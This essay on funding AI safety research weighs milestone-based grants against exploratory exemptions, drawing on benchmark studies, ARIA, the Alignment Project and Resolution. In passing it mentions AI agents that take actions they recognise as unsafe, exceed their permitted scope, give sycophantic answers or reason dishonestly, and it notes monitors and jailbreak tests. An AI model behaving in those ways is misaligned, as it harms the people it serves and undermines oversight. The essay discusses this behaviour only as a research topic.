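Licklider admitted that most people could name nothing the Pentagon had got for its AI money, which shows what happens when researchers can't explain their work to outsiders. Taxpayers can't read the papers and have no particular reason to trust the people who can, who are often the ones receiving the money. Legislators and auditors can check a published target without taking sides in a scientific dispute, and the target offers some protection against favouritism in a field small enough for reviewers and grantees to know one another. It may also protect researchers. DARPA's speech recognition programmes, for example, had regular evaluations that a manager could show to sceptics.

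I expect this argument to matter more to a government than to a foundation, whose trustees can decide for themselves how much to take on trust.

Accountability doesn't strictly require a score. Governments account for other spending through audits and published expert reviews, which outsiders can read even when they can't repeat the analysis.

### Does work on present models carry over?

These arguments would matter much less if scorable work on today's models taught us nothing about more capable ones. Paul Christiano addressed that question in June 2026, in a reply to *PSA*, a post claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which does the kind of foundational work that Aschenbrenner doubted, so he isn't defending his own agenda.

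Christiano estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. Most of them look for incremental improvements rather than methods that would work at any level of capability. He expects many of their techniques and lessons to stay important as systems grow more powerful. His examples include methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge, the science of how training generalises, and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. He also thinks better measurement and scientific understanding may plausibly be most of what the field needs. He knows the standard arguments against this view well and finds them unpersuasive, but he doesn't go through them in this reply.

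Another participant in the discussion raised the main objection, that people who want to align current systems will be drawn to whatever works now, and the easiest of those methods may work only because the models are weak. Reading a model's written reasoning may be an example, since it helps only while the reasoning is honest and people can follow it. A different participant argued more harshly that nobody can safely test a method on a superintelligent system, so the lack of feedback is part of the problem and not a reason to choose a different one.

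Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then take the next step towards aligning a superintelligence. This way, results only have to carry over from today's models to slightly better ones. The weak point is that somebody has to judge the research, which is a fuzzy task. Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. One of his readers worried that closely related models would share the same subtle errors of judgement, so repeating the work wouldn't expose them.

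Christiano also conceded to the critics that he sees a real chance that incremental methods will break down during rapid growth in AI capability, or never work particularly well. He thinks machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community predictably underrate foundational work. If he's right, incremental work can be valuable and funders can still be funding too much of it relative to foundational work. His argument therefore answers the claim that Bob's work is useless, but it doesn't rule out streetlight bias.

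### The argument from short time

If very powerful AI systems are close, slow research may finish too late. Leike thinks that AI systems have begun to automate AI research and that there may be little time left to work out how to align superintelligence. Researchers who get fast feedback can make more attempts in the time available.

In the earlier invented example, the legible problem was worth 10 units and the illegible one 40. Suppose now that each attempt on the legible problem takes three months and has a 10% chance of success, while each attempt on the illegible one takes three years and has a 40% chance.

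| Time left | Chance of solving the legible problem | Chance of solving the illegible problem | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 0% | 3.4 and 0 |
| 3 years | 72% | 40% | 7.2 and 16 |
| 12 years | 99% | 87% | 9.9 and 34.8 |

With one year left, the legible problem is the only sensible choice, but with three years left it is the worse one, despite allowing twelve attempts. If a funder thinks one year and three years are equally likely, the expected value is 5.3 for the legible problem and 8 for the illegible one. If the illegible problem were worth half as much, its expected value would be 4, and the legible problem would be the better choice. A short timeline therefore favours fast feedback mainly when the slow work is unlikely to be finished, which a funder has to estimate case by case. The table's figures are also calculated as if attempts were independent. Feedback should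 improve later attempts, which would help the legible problem unless the first few attempts use up the good ideas.

Short AI timelines can also count against funding scorable work. Leike expects automated researchers to do best where progress is measurable, because they can try many things and keep what scores well. If he is right, a three-year grant for improving a benchmark may pay people to do what an AI system could soon do cheaply. People would be more useful working on questions that still lack a test, or building the tests. This argument depends on the AI systems arriving in time and being trustworthy enough to use, so a funder who doubts either would still want people working on the scorable problems now.

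### Whether safety scores measure safety

The case for milestones assumes that a better score means a safer system, or at least better safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested part of that assumption by examining how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. When a benchmark does track it, a developer can improve the score by training a larger model and call the result safety progress. Hendrycks, who wants measurement to work, co-wrote the paper.

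They first collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the single weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one by that benchmark, while a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on it.

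| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models on hard questions | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
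| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

The SAT and ACT mathematics tests, used for American university entrance, correlate at 81.5%. TruthfulQA correlates with general capability about as closely as these two tests correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They named grant applications as one place where it does harm, because researchers can present capabilities work as safety work to please a funder.

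TruthfulQA would therefore make a poor milestone, since a grantee could pass it by switching to a newer model. But resistance to jailbreaks, the usual example of work that milestones overfund, would make a fairly good one, because models didn't become more resistant just by being larger. The same correlations can also help a funder choose between problems. If a property improves as models grow, researchers can leave it to the companies and work on one that doesn't, which is roughly what Ren and colleagues recommend.

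Sometimes the fault lies in the formula and not in the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If a model is right with probability p and always states confidence c, it works out as

> Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

where lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and says 60%. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time but says 80% is off by 15 points, yet it scores 0.07. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, against 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone. A funder who wrote the wrong one into a contract would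 be paying for accuracy.

A contract could also require the grantee to show an improvement on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues consider such rules weak because researchers have tended to drop them in later work. A funder is better placed than a research community to enforce them, since it can withhold payment. But a team held to this rule for three years may end up with a good result on a model nobody uses.

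Ren and colleagues go further and argue that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety and that empirical measurement should replace it. Their data don't support that conclusion. They compared benchmarks with one another and left out areas, such as transparency, that had no well-established benchmark. They showed that verbal arguments are bad at predicting which benchmarks track capability, but that is a narrower failing. They also acknowledge that speculation can identify risks early, citing corrigibility as an example.

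*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing agree. Among safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, model rankings were often only weakly correlated. That doesn't necessarily make any of the benchmarks wrong, because "bias", for example, may cover several properties. But the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias test, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

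In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which act through software tools. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, and the headline score is calculated in such a way that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. A program that always answers "unsafe" would therefore meet a milestone of 0.65 on R-Judge.

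The same study shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the relationship vanished (+0.02). Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and treat their analyses as exploratory, but the R-Judge result is arithmetic and doesn't depend on that. They also found some welcome agreement between benchmarks, as models that refused harmful multi-step tasks tended to resist jailbreaks too.

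Reviews of the wider literature are similarly mixed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and finds that they address a broad range of risks but lack mature methods. Several of the benchmarks record agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, so testing only whether a model recognises unsafe actions could miss unsafe behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends, among other things, that designers map what they can and can't measure. None of these reviewers wants to give up on benchmarks, but a funder who chooses an existing one today has a fair chance of choosing a bad one.

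### Targets that expire

A good benchmark can also stop being useful before the grant ends. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, though it tests capability rather than safety. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's later rescoring. In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up for like-for-like comparison. If a three-year grant had begun in March with a final target of 50%, the target would have looked bold because it required a hundredfold improvement. A model the grantee had nothing to do with would have passed it in about six months.

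Safety tests can also stop measuring progress. Leike reports that one kind of misbehaviour by Anthropic's agents fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. GPT-6 Astra already has a failure rate of zero on OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope. Once a failure rate reaches zero, the test can still catch a relapse, but it can't show further progress, so a team with two years left on its grant has no more improvement to report on it. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct but now mostly reflect general performance. If so, the scores keep changing, and the funder may not notice that they now measure something different.

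Funders can revise targets, as DARPA's managers do by Jackel's account, and a three-year programme in this field needs some way to change course. But revision weakens the arguments for having milestones. If the grantee proposes the new target, the funder is again relying on the grantee's word. If the programme manager sets it, the manager needs to understand the research well enough to know what is now difficult, which is the expertise that milestones were supposed to make unnecessary. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a target was revised because circumstances changed or because the team was about to miss it.

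A funder can limit the damage by setting the rule for revising a milestone in advance. The contract might require the team to beat the best public method on whatever model is current at the test date, with an outside laboratory choosing the model. The target then stays current as models improve, and the team gets no credit for improvements it didn't make. This is harder on the team, which can do good work and still miss the target because a company published a better method the month before. The rule also works only if the test still measures the right thing, and someone has to judge whether it does.

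## The case for mixed portfolios and exemptions

Even a well-designed milestone needs someone's judgement to keep it current, so a funder could use milestones only where judging them is easy. The jailbreak team would keep its test and its gates, while the correctability team would work under an exploratory exemption, a rule that frees part of a budget, or part of a grant's term, from measurable milestones. A funder who deliberately divides a budget this way has a mixed portfolio. Supporters of this approach only have to show that neither kind of research should get all the money, not that conceptual research is more valuable.

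### Why a field might divide its labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the classic argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who want the structure of an important molecule and can either study it with X-rays or build models by inspired guesswork. Each method becomes more likely to succeed as more people work on it, but each new person adds less than the last. If every chemist asks only which method is more promising, they will all choose the same one, even though the field as a whole may do better if a few of them work on the other.

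In a hypothetical example, ten chemists have a 60% chance of success if they all use the better of two methods. If only eight use it, their chance is 58%, and the other two have a 15% chance with the worse method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 64% (1 − 0.42 × 0.85). Moving two chemists lowers the better method's chance by 2 points, but their work on the other method adds about 6, so the overall chance rises by about 4 points.

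Kitcher also claimed that the desire for credit can produce this division without any planning. If eight chemists share a 58% chance of fame, each has about a 7% chance, while each of the two on the worse method has 7.5%. An ambitious chemist may therefore choose the less promising method because it is less crowded. But this depends on everyone being able to tell who found the structure. In AI safety, a researcher who works out what correctability is may get little credit, because her colleagues could argue for years about whether she has. A funder who wants people on that problem probably has to fund it deliberately rather than leave the split to researchers.

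Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon turned the idea into a computer simulation in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). In their model, research approaches are points on a map, and the height of each point is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Some simulated scientists, the followers, take approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. The mavericks did much better than the followers and made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

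Later writers found serious problems with the model. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced its main conclusions to errors and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objected that the model implied everyone should be a maverick, which she blamed on implausible assumptions. In her own version, a division of labour does help, provided scientists are flexible enough about changing their approach. Shahar Avin (2019) added a central funder in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. On large landscapes, a funder who gave some grants at random did better than one who relied on peer review.

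The simulations give some support to variety in general, but they leave out the difficulty that makes people ask for exemptions for conceptual research. In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, a scientist learns how significant an approach is as soon as she tries it. Someone who funds work on correctability may not know how significant it is even after the grant has ended.

### How large the exempt share should be

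A small model gives a feel for the size of the gain. A funder has 100 units of money, puts x into scorable work and the rest into exploratory work, and gets a total value of

> V = a√x + b√(100 − x)

The weights a and b are the productivity of each kind of work. The square roots build in diminishing returns, so that four times the money buys twice the results. At the best split, moving one more unit in either direction gains nothing:

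> a / (2√x) = b / (2√(100 − x)), and therefore x : (100 − x) = a² : b²

The value at that split is 10√(a² + b²), compared with 10a if the whole budget goes to scorable work. With a = 3 and b = 1, the best split is 90/10 and yields 31.6 instead of 30, a gain of about 5%. If the weights are equal, the best split is 50/50 and the gain is 41%. The table compares several budgets with an entirely scorable one.

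| Weights | Best split (scorable/exploratory) | Gain from the best split | Gain from exempting 10% | Gain from exempting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 1 | 90/10 | 5% | 5% | −6% |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 80/20 | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| a = b | 50/50 | 41% | 26% | 41% |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 10/90 | 216% | 90% | 183% |

So the case for exemption ranges from marginal to overwhelming depending on the weights, which nobody has measured. Wentworth would presumably put b far above a, while people who think theory has contributed little to machine learning would do the reverse. Squaring the weights amplifies this disagreement. If two funders agree on a but one's estimate of b is three times the other's, the funder with the higher estimate will want nine times as much exploratory money per unit of scorable money.

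Exempting 10% looks safe in the table whatever the weights, partly because of the formula. A square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first pound spent on exploratory work always appears worthwhile. Real exploratory work may need a few people for a few years before it produces anything. Suppose the first 20 units achieve nothing. With a = 3 and b = 1, the best mixed budget then yields 28.3, compared with 30 from scorable work alone. Under this assumption, a mixed budget does better than funding scorable work alone only if b is more than half of a, and a 10% exemption is wasted because it falls below the 20-unit threshold.

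### Six ways to exempt work

The simplest design is a ring-fenced share, where the funder sets aside part of its budget and promises not to score the projects it supports. Grantees have to show at the outset that their projects belong in this category, and afterwards report honestly on what they did with the money. The money is reserved for the category, not for any particular project, so the funder still has to choose between applicants without scores. Avin's result suggests choosing by lottery among the plausible ones, though few funders would want to defend that to their trustees.

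A funder can also support researchers for years at a time instead of funding specific projects. The usual example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical researchers in the United States. It selects people with strong records and reviews what they have done after five or more years. This suits established scientists better than newcomers, and few people in conceptual AI safety have long records.

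A third design ties funding to inputs such as hires, working hours or computing power. The grantee has to build the team she promised but can take the research in any direction. Anyone can check whether she hired four mathematicians, but that doesn't show whether they are making progress.

Deliverables that sharpen a question come closer to the research itself. The grantee owes a definition, a counterexample or an impossibility result, meaning a proof that nothing can have all of certain properties at once. The correctability team's milestone from earlier would become something like this:

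> By month 12, the team has published one of the following: a definition of correctability, along with a list of the cases it handles badly; two cases that no single definition can classify sensibly; or a proof that no system can have three stated properties at once.

This corrects one fault of the original milestone, which counted it as a failure if the team discovered that no definition works. But the team could prove that three properties nobody wanted are incompatible, so someone who understands the subject still has to read the proof.

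Funders can also let applicants write their own milestones and revise them as they learn. Applicants then have to make a forecast and later admit when it was wrong. They usually know better than the funder what is hard, but they also have a reason to promise what is easy. If every team meets every milestone it wrote, the funder should suspect that the milestones were too easy.

Finally, a funder can award prizes for work that turned out to matter. The researcher promises nothing in advance, and judging is easier in hindsight because other people have by then either used her work or ignored it. But she needs an income in the meantime. If two years of work cost her £100,000 and she has a one in five chance of winning, the prize must be £500,000 for her to break even on average, and more if she dislikes risk. Prizes therefore suit people who already have salaries, while a small new group would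 need to borrow against a result it may never get.

### Resolution's conditions on hiring and compute

The largest recent example uses inputs. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, agreed in 2026 to give $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit first launched as Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and from Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. They want reasons to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be safe. They plan to pursue a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, and they say openly that all of them could fail.

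Resolution says that $108 million of the grant is a base, which includes a small budget for making grants to others, and that the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Roughly a third of the money is therefore conditional, but the announced conditions don't include proving theorems or reaching benchmark scores. The grant's purpose is for Resolution to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so a good impossibility result would count as success.

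Conditions of this kind favour some problems over others, however. An agenda that runs thousands of automated experiments needs a lot of computing power, while work on defining correctability may need almost none. If part of the grant depends on computing needs, the organisation has a reason to favour the first agenda. Likewise, a research director who does her best work with five colleagues may feel some pressure to hire ten. Resolution has already said it wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Whether pressure to hire distorts its choices will depend on how Coefficient Giving interprets "hiring success".

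The freedom may also be temporary. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works. Its founders think that proofs and experiments together make real progress easier to recognise, and later funders will presumably want to see such progress.

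A handful of research directors at the organisation will have substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, and will report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. The founders think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and they worry that urgent work could narrow their own staff's research in the same way.

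They also want their researchers in close contact, which could make that worse. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods and share their results. Groups with fewer connections took longer but settled on the better method more often, because a run of bad luck was less likely to make everyone give up on it at once. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the benefit appears only in a fairly narrow range of hard problems. Resolution would reply that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that compare notes every six months will do so only a few times before it arrives.

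### The Alignment Project's broad subjects and ordinary rules

A fund can support an unusual range of subjects without exempting any of them. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, according to a press release reposted by Granted AI. The official total was then £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. (Resolution's founders call it a £30 million project.) At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, the base of Resolution's grant alone is about three times as large.

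The successful projects come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A Stanford team is studying a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

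OpenAI gave a portfolio argument for its contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It says that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, and that outsiders should explore conceptual, theoretical and blue-sky ideas. It particularly wants work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models grow. In Kitcher's terms, this is a claim about correlation. In the invented chemistry example, the two methods together had a 64% chance of success because they were independent. If the second method could work only when the first did, the chance would be 58%, and assigning anyone to it would be a mistake. If the second worked only when the first failed, the chance would be 73%. So a funder choosing exploratory projects should consider whether they would succeed where mainstream methods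 fail, as well as how likely they are to succeed overall.

The selection criteria were more conventional than the subjects. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors considered five questions:

- **Relevance.** Does the proposal define its problem well and advance the project's research priorities?
- **Feasibility.** Does it have clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic budget and timeline?
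- **Innovation.** Is it original, going beyond incremental improvements to existing work?
- **Actionability.** Will it have clear, tangible outputs and a route to practical use?
- **Team and resources.** Are the people and the money they request likely to deliver?

The third criterion favours exploratory work, but the second and fourth favour applicants who can say in advance what they will produce. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, subject to reports based on milestones, and at the end checks whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes.

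The original timetable also allowed only a week between the deadline for first-stage applications and the results. The review may have taken longer in practice, but assessing 800 applications in a week would have left little time for arguments that are hard to follow. Müller's warning that hurried panels look at what they can assess quickly seems to apply.

AISI softened these rules by giving shortlisted applicants about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them revise their plans before a separate panel judged the result. A good sponsor could help a theorist find a deliverable that would show real progress instead of one that only looks good. Some of the 60 projects may be quite exploratory for that reason. But AISI has varied the subjects it funds more than its funding rules, and the correctability team would still have to agree on outcomes for the final check.

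The ministry's February announcement promised a second round that summer, but AISI later changed its plans. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and gives no reason, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. Resolution has recruited several members of the alignment team that ran the project, which may or may not have contributed to the change.

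### ARIA's different rules for different work

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came closer to a mixed portfolio within a single programme, Safeguarded AI. The £59 million programme originally aimed to give mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting, such as a power grid. ARIA divided the work into technical areas and wrote separate rules for each.

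ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the first call for proposals, gave theorists the loosest rules. The agency said that measures of technical performance would not be the main driver of their area. Applicants chose their own problem and success criteria, such as a mathematical construction having three provable properties, and gave a date by which they expected any positive answer. If the problem turned out to be the wrong one, they could change it after talking to the programme director. ARIA was also willing to let early-career researchers lead projects and to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time.

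Instead of using a score, ARIA planned to survey all the teams confidentially twice a year, asking whose results they were using and how well each team collaborated. The agency wanted to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the group could have assembled. This is a clever way to assess theory, since colleagues notice a useful definition long before its value shows up on any benchmark. But it could undervalue a maverick whose idea nobody else is ready to use.

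Even under this exemption, ARIA wanted several formal criteria that proof-checking software could in principle handle. The exemption therefore suited mathematical work better than philosophical work, and a team that doesn't yet know which properties to formalise would struggle to apply.

It was also small. ARIA budgeted up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, together about 9% of the programme. That is close to the 90/10 split in the example above, though ARIA didn't derive it from such a formula.

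The rules were stricter for work closer to a product. *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025) set a go/no-go gate after 12 months for the teams building software and interfaces. Applicants drafted quarterly milestones, the programme team revised them, and continuation depended on meeting them. But at the gate, ARIA would mainly ask the software teams whether they had worked out what the theorists needed. That was a sensible test for the first year, because the project had no specification yet.

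Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part, was to be a single award of £18 million to a non-profit organisation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for that area, required applicants to propose initial technical milestones, which they and the programme team would refine and finalise at the start of the project. Applicants also had to propose quantitative metrics for each of four objectives, such as building mathematical models of the world and verifying that a plan is safe. For each metric, they had to measure a baseline using off-the-shelf tools and predict how the metric would change over two years, including the improvement that would come from general progress in AI.

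That last requirement addresses targets that expire. If a metric stands at 20 and the applicant expects ordinary AI progress to take it to 60, a promise of 65 adds little. ARIA also left some room for exploration by encouraging applicants to list many research directions and expect to drop most of them. In its April call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence.

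No team ever worked under these rules. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the area. Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for. When he told a colleague that he would probably select no team, the colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

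Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the £18 million went to the area that builds theory and tools, to widen its scope and speed up delivery. ARIA kept the theory work and still describes its work there as long-horizon technical bets. ARIA also dropped the hope of early international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and turned to making society more resilient. The label Technical Area 2 now refers to applications, beginning with cybersecurity.

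ARIA set aside £20 million for those applications in its cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Three to six teams will build critical software with proofs of its security properties, working in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one, and in the last week they review the attack and choose a new target with ARIA. These rules are very different from the ones for theory, but the target is revised every cycle, so it can't be out of date for long.

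### Flexible management or drift towards the demonstrable?

One can read these changes as good management. ARIA saw that someone else was about to do the work and moved the money before signing a contract. That is a judgement about value, and it fits badly with streetlight bias, because the cancelled area, Technical Area 2, was full of baselines and metrics that would have given ARIA easy numbers to show. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing contracts for theory and tools went ahead unchanged, and the first-phase application projects would run to their scheduled end.

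The other reading is that ARIA drifted towards what it could demonstrate. The agency had planned to show its methods working in fields such as energy, transport and health, but it dropped the second phase of those projects in favour of cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's two reasons for the new applications was that society may change sooner than he had thought. The programme therefore needs to have an impact sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. Ammann describes verified systems in the funded domains as the most measurable effect the programme will have in its lifetime. ARIA has therefore moved its application money towards a field where results come quickly and outsiders can test them.

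The eight-week cycle could push further in that direction. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4, a small and very secure operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. A team of four working for six weeks puts in less than half a person-year. To complete something comparable in one cycle, AI tools would have to make the team nearly sixty times as productive. Teams can build on earlier targets, and the tools may become that good, but until then teams have a reason to pick components they can finish in one cycle.

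Visible progress was clearly part of cybersecurity's appeal to ARIA, but it wasn't the only reason for the choice. AI systems had started finding serious flaws in widely used software, and ARIA argued that defenders needed help urgently. To show streetlight bias, a critic would have to argue that ARIA would have kept the energy and transport projects if their progress had been as quick to see. Dalrymple's remark about feedback makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

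On balance, good management explains the cancellation of Technical Area 2 better than drift does, though drift explains at least part of the change in applications. The evidence about the cancellation is largely Dalrymple's own account, which ARIA published. Knowing how the agency divided the extra £18 million between theory and software would allow a firmer test. If nearly all of it went to software, the long-horizon work survived but became a smaller share of the total.

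Flexibility also had drawbacks for people outside ARIA. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months, and others could apply unpaid. The application ran to 30 to 50 pages and required at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. A programme director who can change course in a conversation will sometimes save £18 million, but researchers deciding whether to commit two years to a difficult question may prefer a funder who moves more slowly.

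### Objections to exemptions

Critics of exemptions worry most about giving out money without conditions. In the earlier example of ten teams, the funder without a gate paid $15 million for each good project. Exempting work from milestones brings that cost back unless another check replaces the gate.

A fixed sum and a fixed end date at least limit the loss. The funder can also ask for a halfway review by experts with the power to end the grant, though this relies on their judgment rather than a metric and is only as good as the experts. The funder could also pay researchers for candour. A researcher as stuck as Wentworth's Alice would have less reason to write hopeful reports for three years if she would get six more months of salary for leaving early. That is a sixth of three years' pay, so the funder could afford it even if it only sometimes worked.

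A second worry is that the "exploratory" label could be misused. Ren and colleagues warned that researchers could present capabilities work as safety research, and researchers could just as easily present stalled work as exploratory. Suppose 40 teams apply for an exemption with good reason, and 20 robustness teams apply because they expect to miss their targets. A third of the applicants would then be trying to avoid a test. Funders can also misuse the label by filling the exempt share with projects that are unlikely to fail, so that the annual report shows a healthy percentage of exploratory work.

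ARIA's requirements for theorists offer some protection against this. Applicants had to explain where earlier work fell short, compare two or three possible approaches, and show how the project differed from what they would have done without the money. A team that only wants to avoid a test will find these questions harder to answer than a team with a real research problem. But judging the answers takes expertise, and a fluent applicant may do well anyway.

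The exempt share may also be cut first when money is short, because the manager of the robustness budget can point to a falling failure rate, while the manager of the exploratory budget has to ask for patience. In the model with a = 3 and b = 1, cutting a budget of 100 to 90 lowers total value by about 5% if both kinds of work shrink in proportion, and by 10% if the whole cut falls on exploratory work and wipes it out. Protecting the scored work therefore doubles the loss, and the metrics won't show the extra loss.

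The recent cases don't show this happening. ARIA kept its theory area and cancelled one with metrics. The Alignment Project, whose second round looks unlikely, paid its grantees against milestones. Two cases are too few to be reassuring, especially since both funders were spending on AI safety at a time of rising concern. A funder could guard against cuts by committing the exempt money for several years or paying it in advance, but it would then lose its easiest way to stop a project that is making no progress.

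## Where AI safety money has gone

The available figures on AI safety funding show a tilt towards experiments and evaluations. This only partly matches the preference for work with visible progress that critics of milestones mostly take for granted, and the figures give little reason to think that milestones caused the tilt.

### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

In October 2024, a member of LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss strategy, spent a few hours sorting the grants in the public database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The database listed $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of that, about $19 million, while funding for everything else had fallen steeply.

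| Year | Technical safety grants outside evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1m |
| 2023 | $43.4m |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8m |

The fall over two years is 83%, and more than a third of it had happened by the end of 2023.

The LessWrong member classified most grants by name alone and warned of errors. The data also covered only the first ten months of the year. Grants outside evaluations came to about $9 million in that time, or $10.8 million for the full year if grantmaking continued at the same rate. Because the foundation makes large grants, a single one in December could throw off this projection.

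Open Philanthropy gave higher figures in its own review of 2024. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research, and its technical team had spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. By these figures, agent benchmarks received about half the money instead of two thirds. Funding for other research was more than twice the projected amount, but would still be about 60% lower than in 2022, if the two sets of figures are comparable.

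Neither set measures exactly what the critics complain about. The critics contrast scorable work with conceptual work, whereas the count contrasts evaluations with everything else, including robustness, interpretability and the training of new researchers. Cutting every robustness grant would have made the table look worse by raising the evaluations' share, even though robustness work is also scorable. The LessWrong member worried instead that evaluations show when dangerous systems have arrived but don't make any system safe.

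### A choice of topic

Most of the 2024 evaluation grants came from one Open Philanthropy call for proposals, for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Princeton, for example, got about $1.05 million for a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon got about $547,000 for one on office work done through the web. Open Philanthropy chose the topic before any milestones could affect who got funded. Correctability research was outside the scope of the call, so teams working on it didn't lose this money by missing a milestone.

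Streetlight bias could still have influenced the choice of topic, but Open Philanthropy's stated reason for funding benchmarks is that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of them to help measure whether AI can assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. Officials need that measurement to decide what to do about a model, so a funder can choose to pay for it simply because it is useful.

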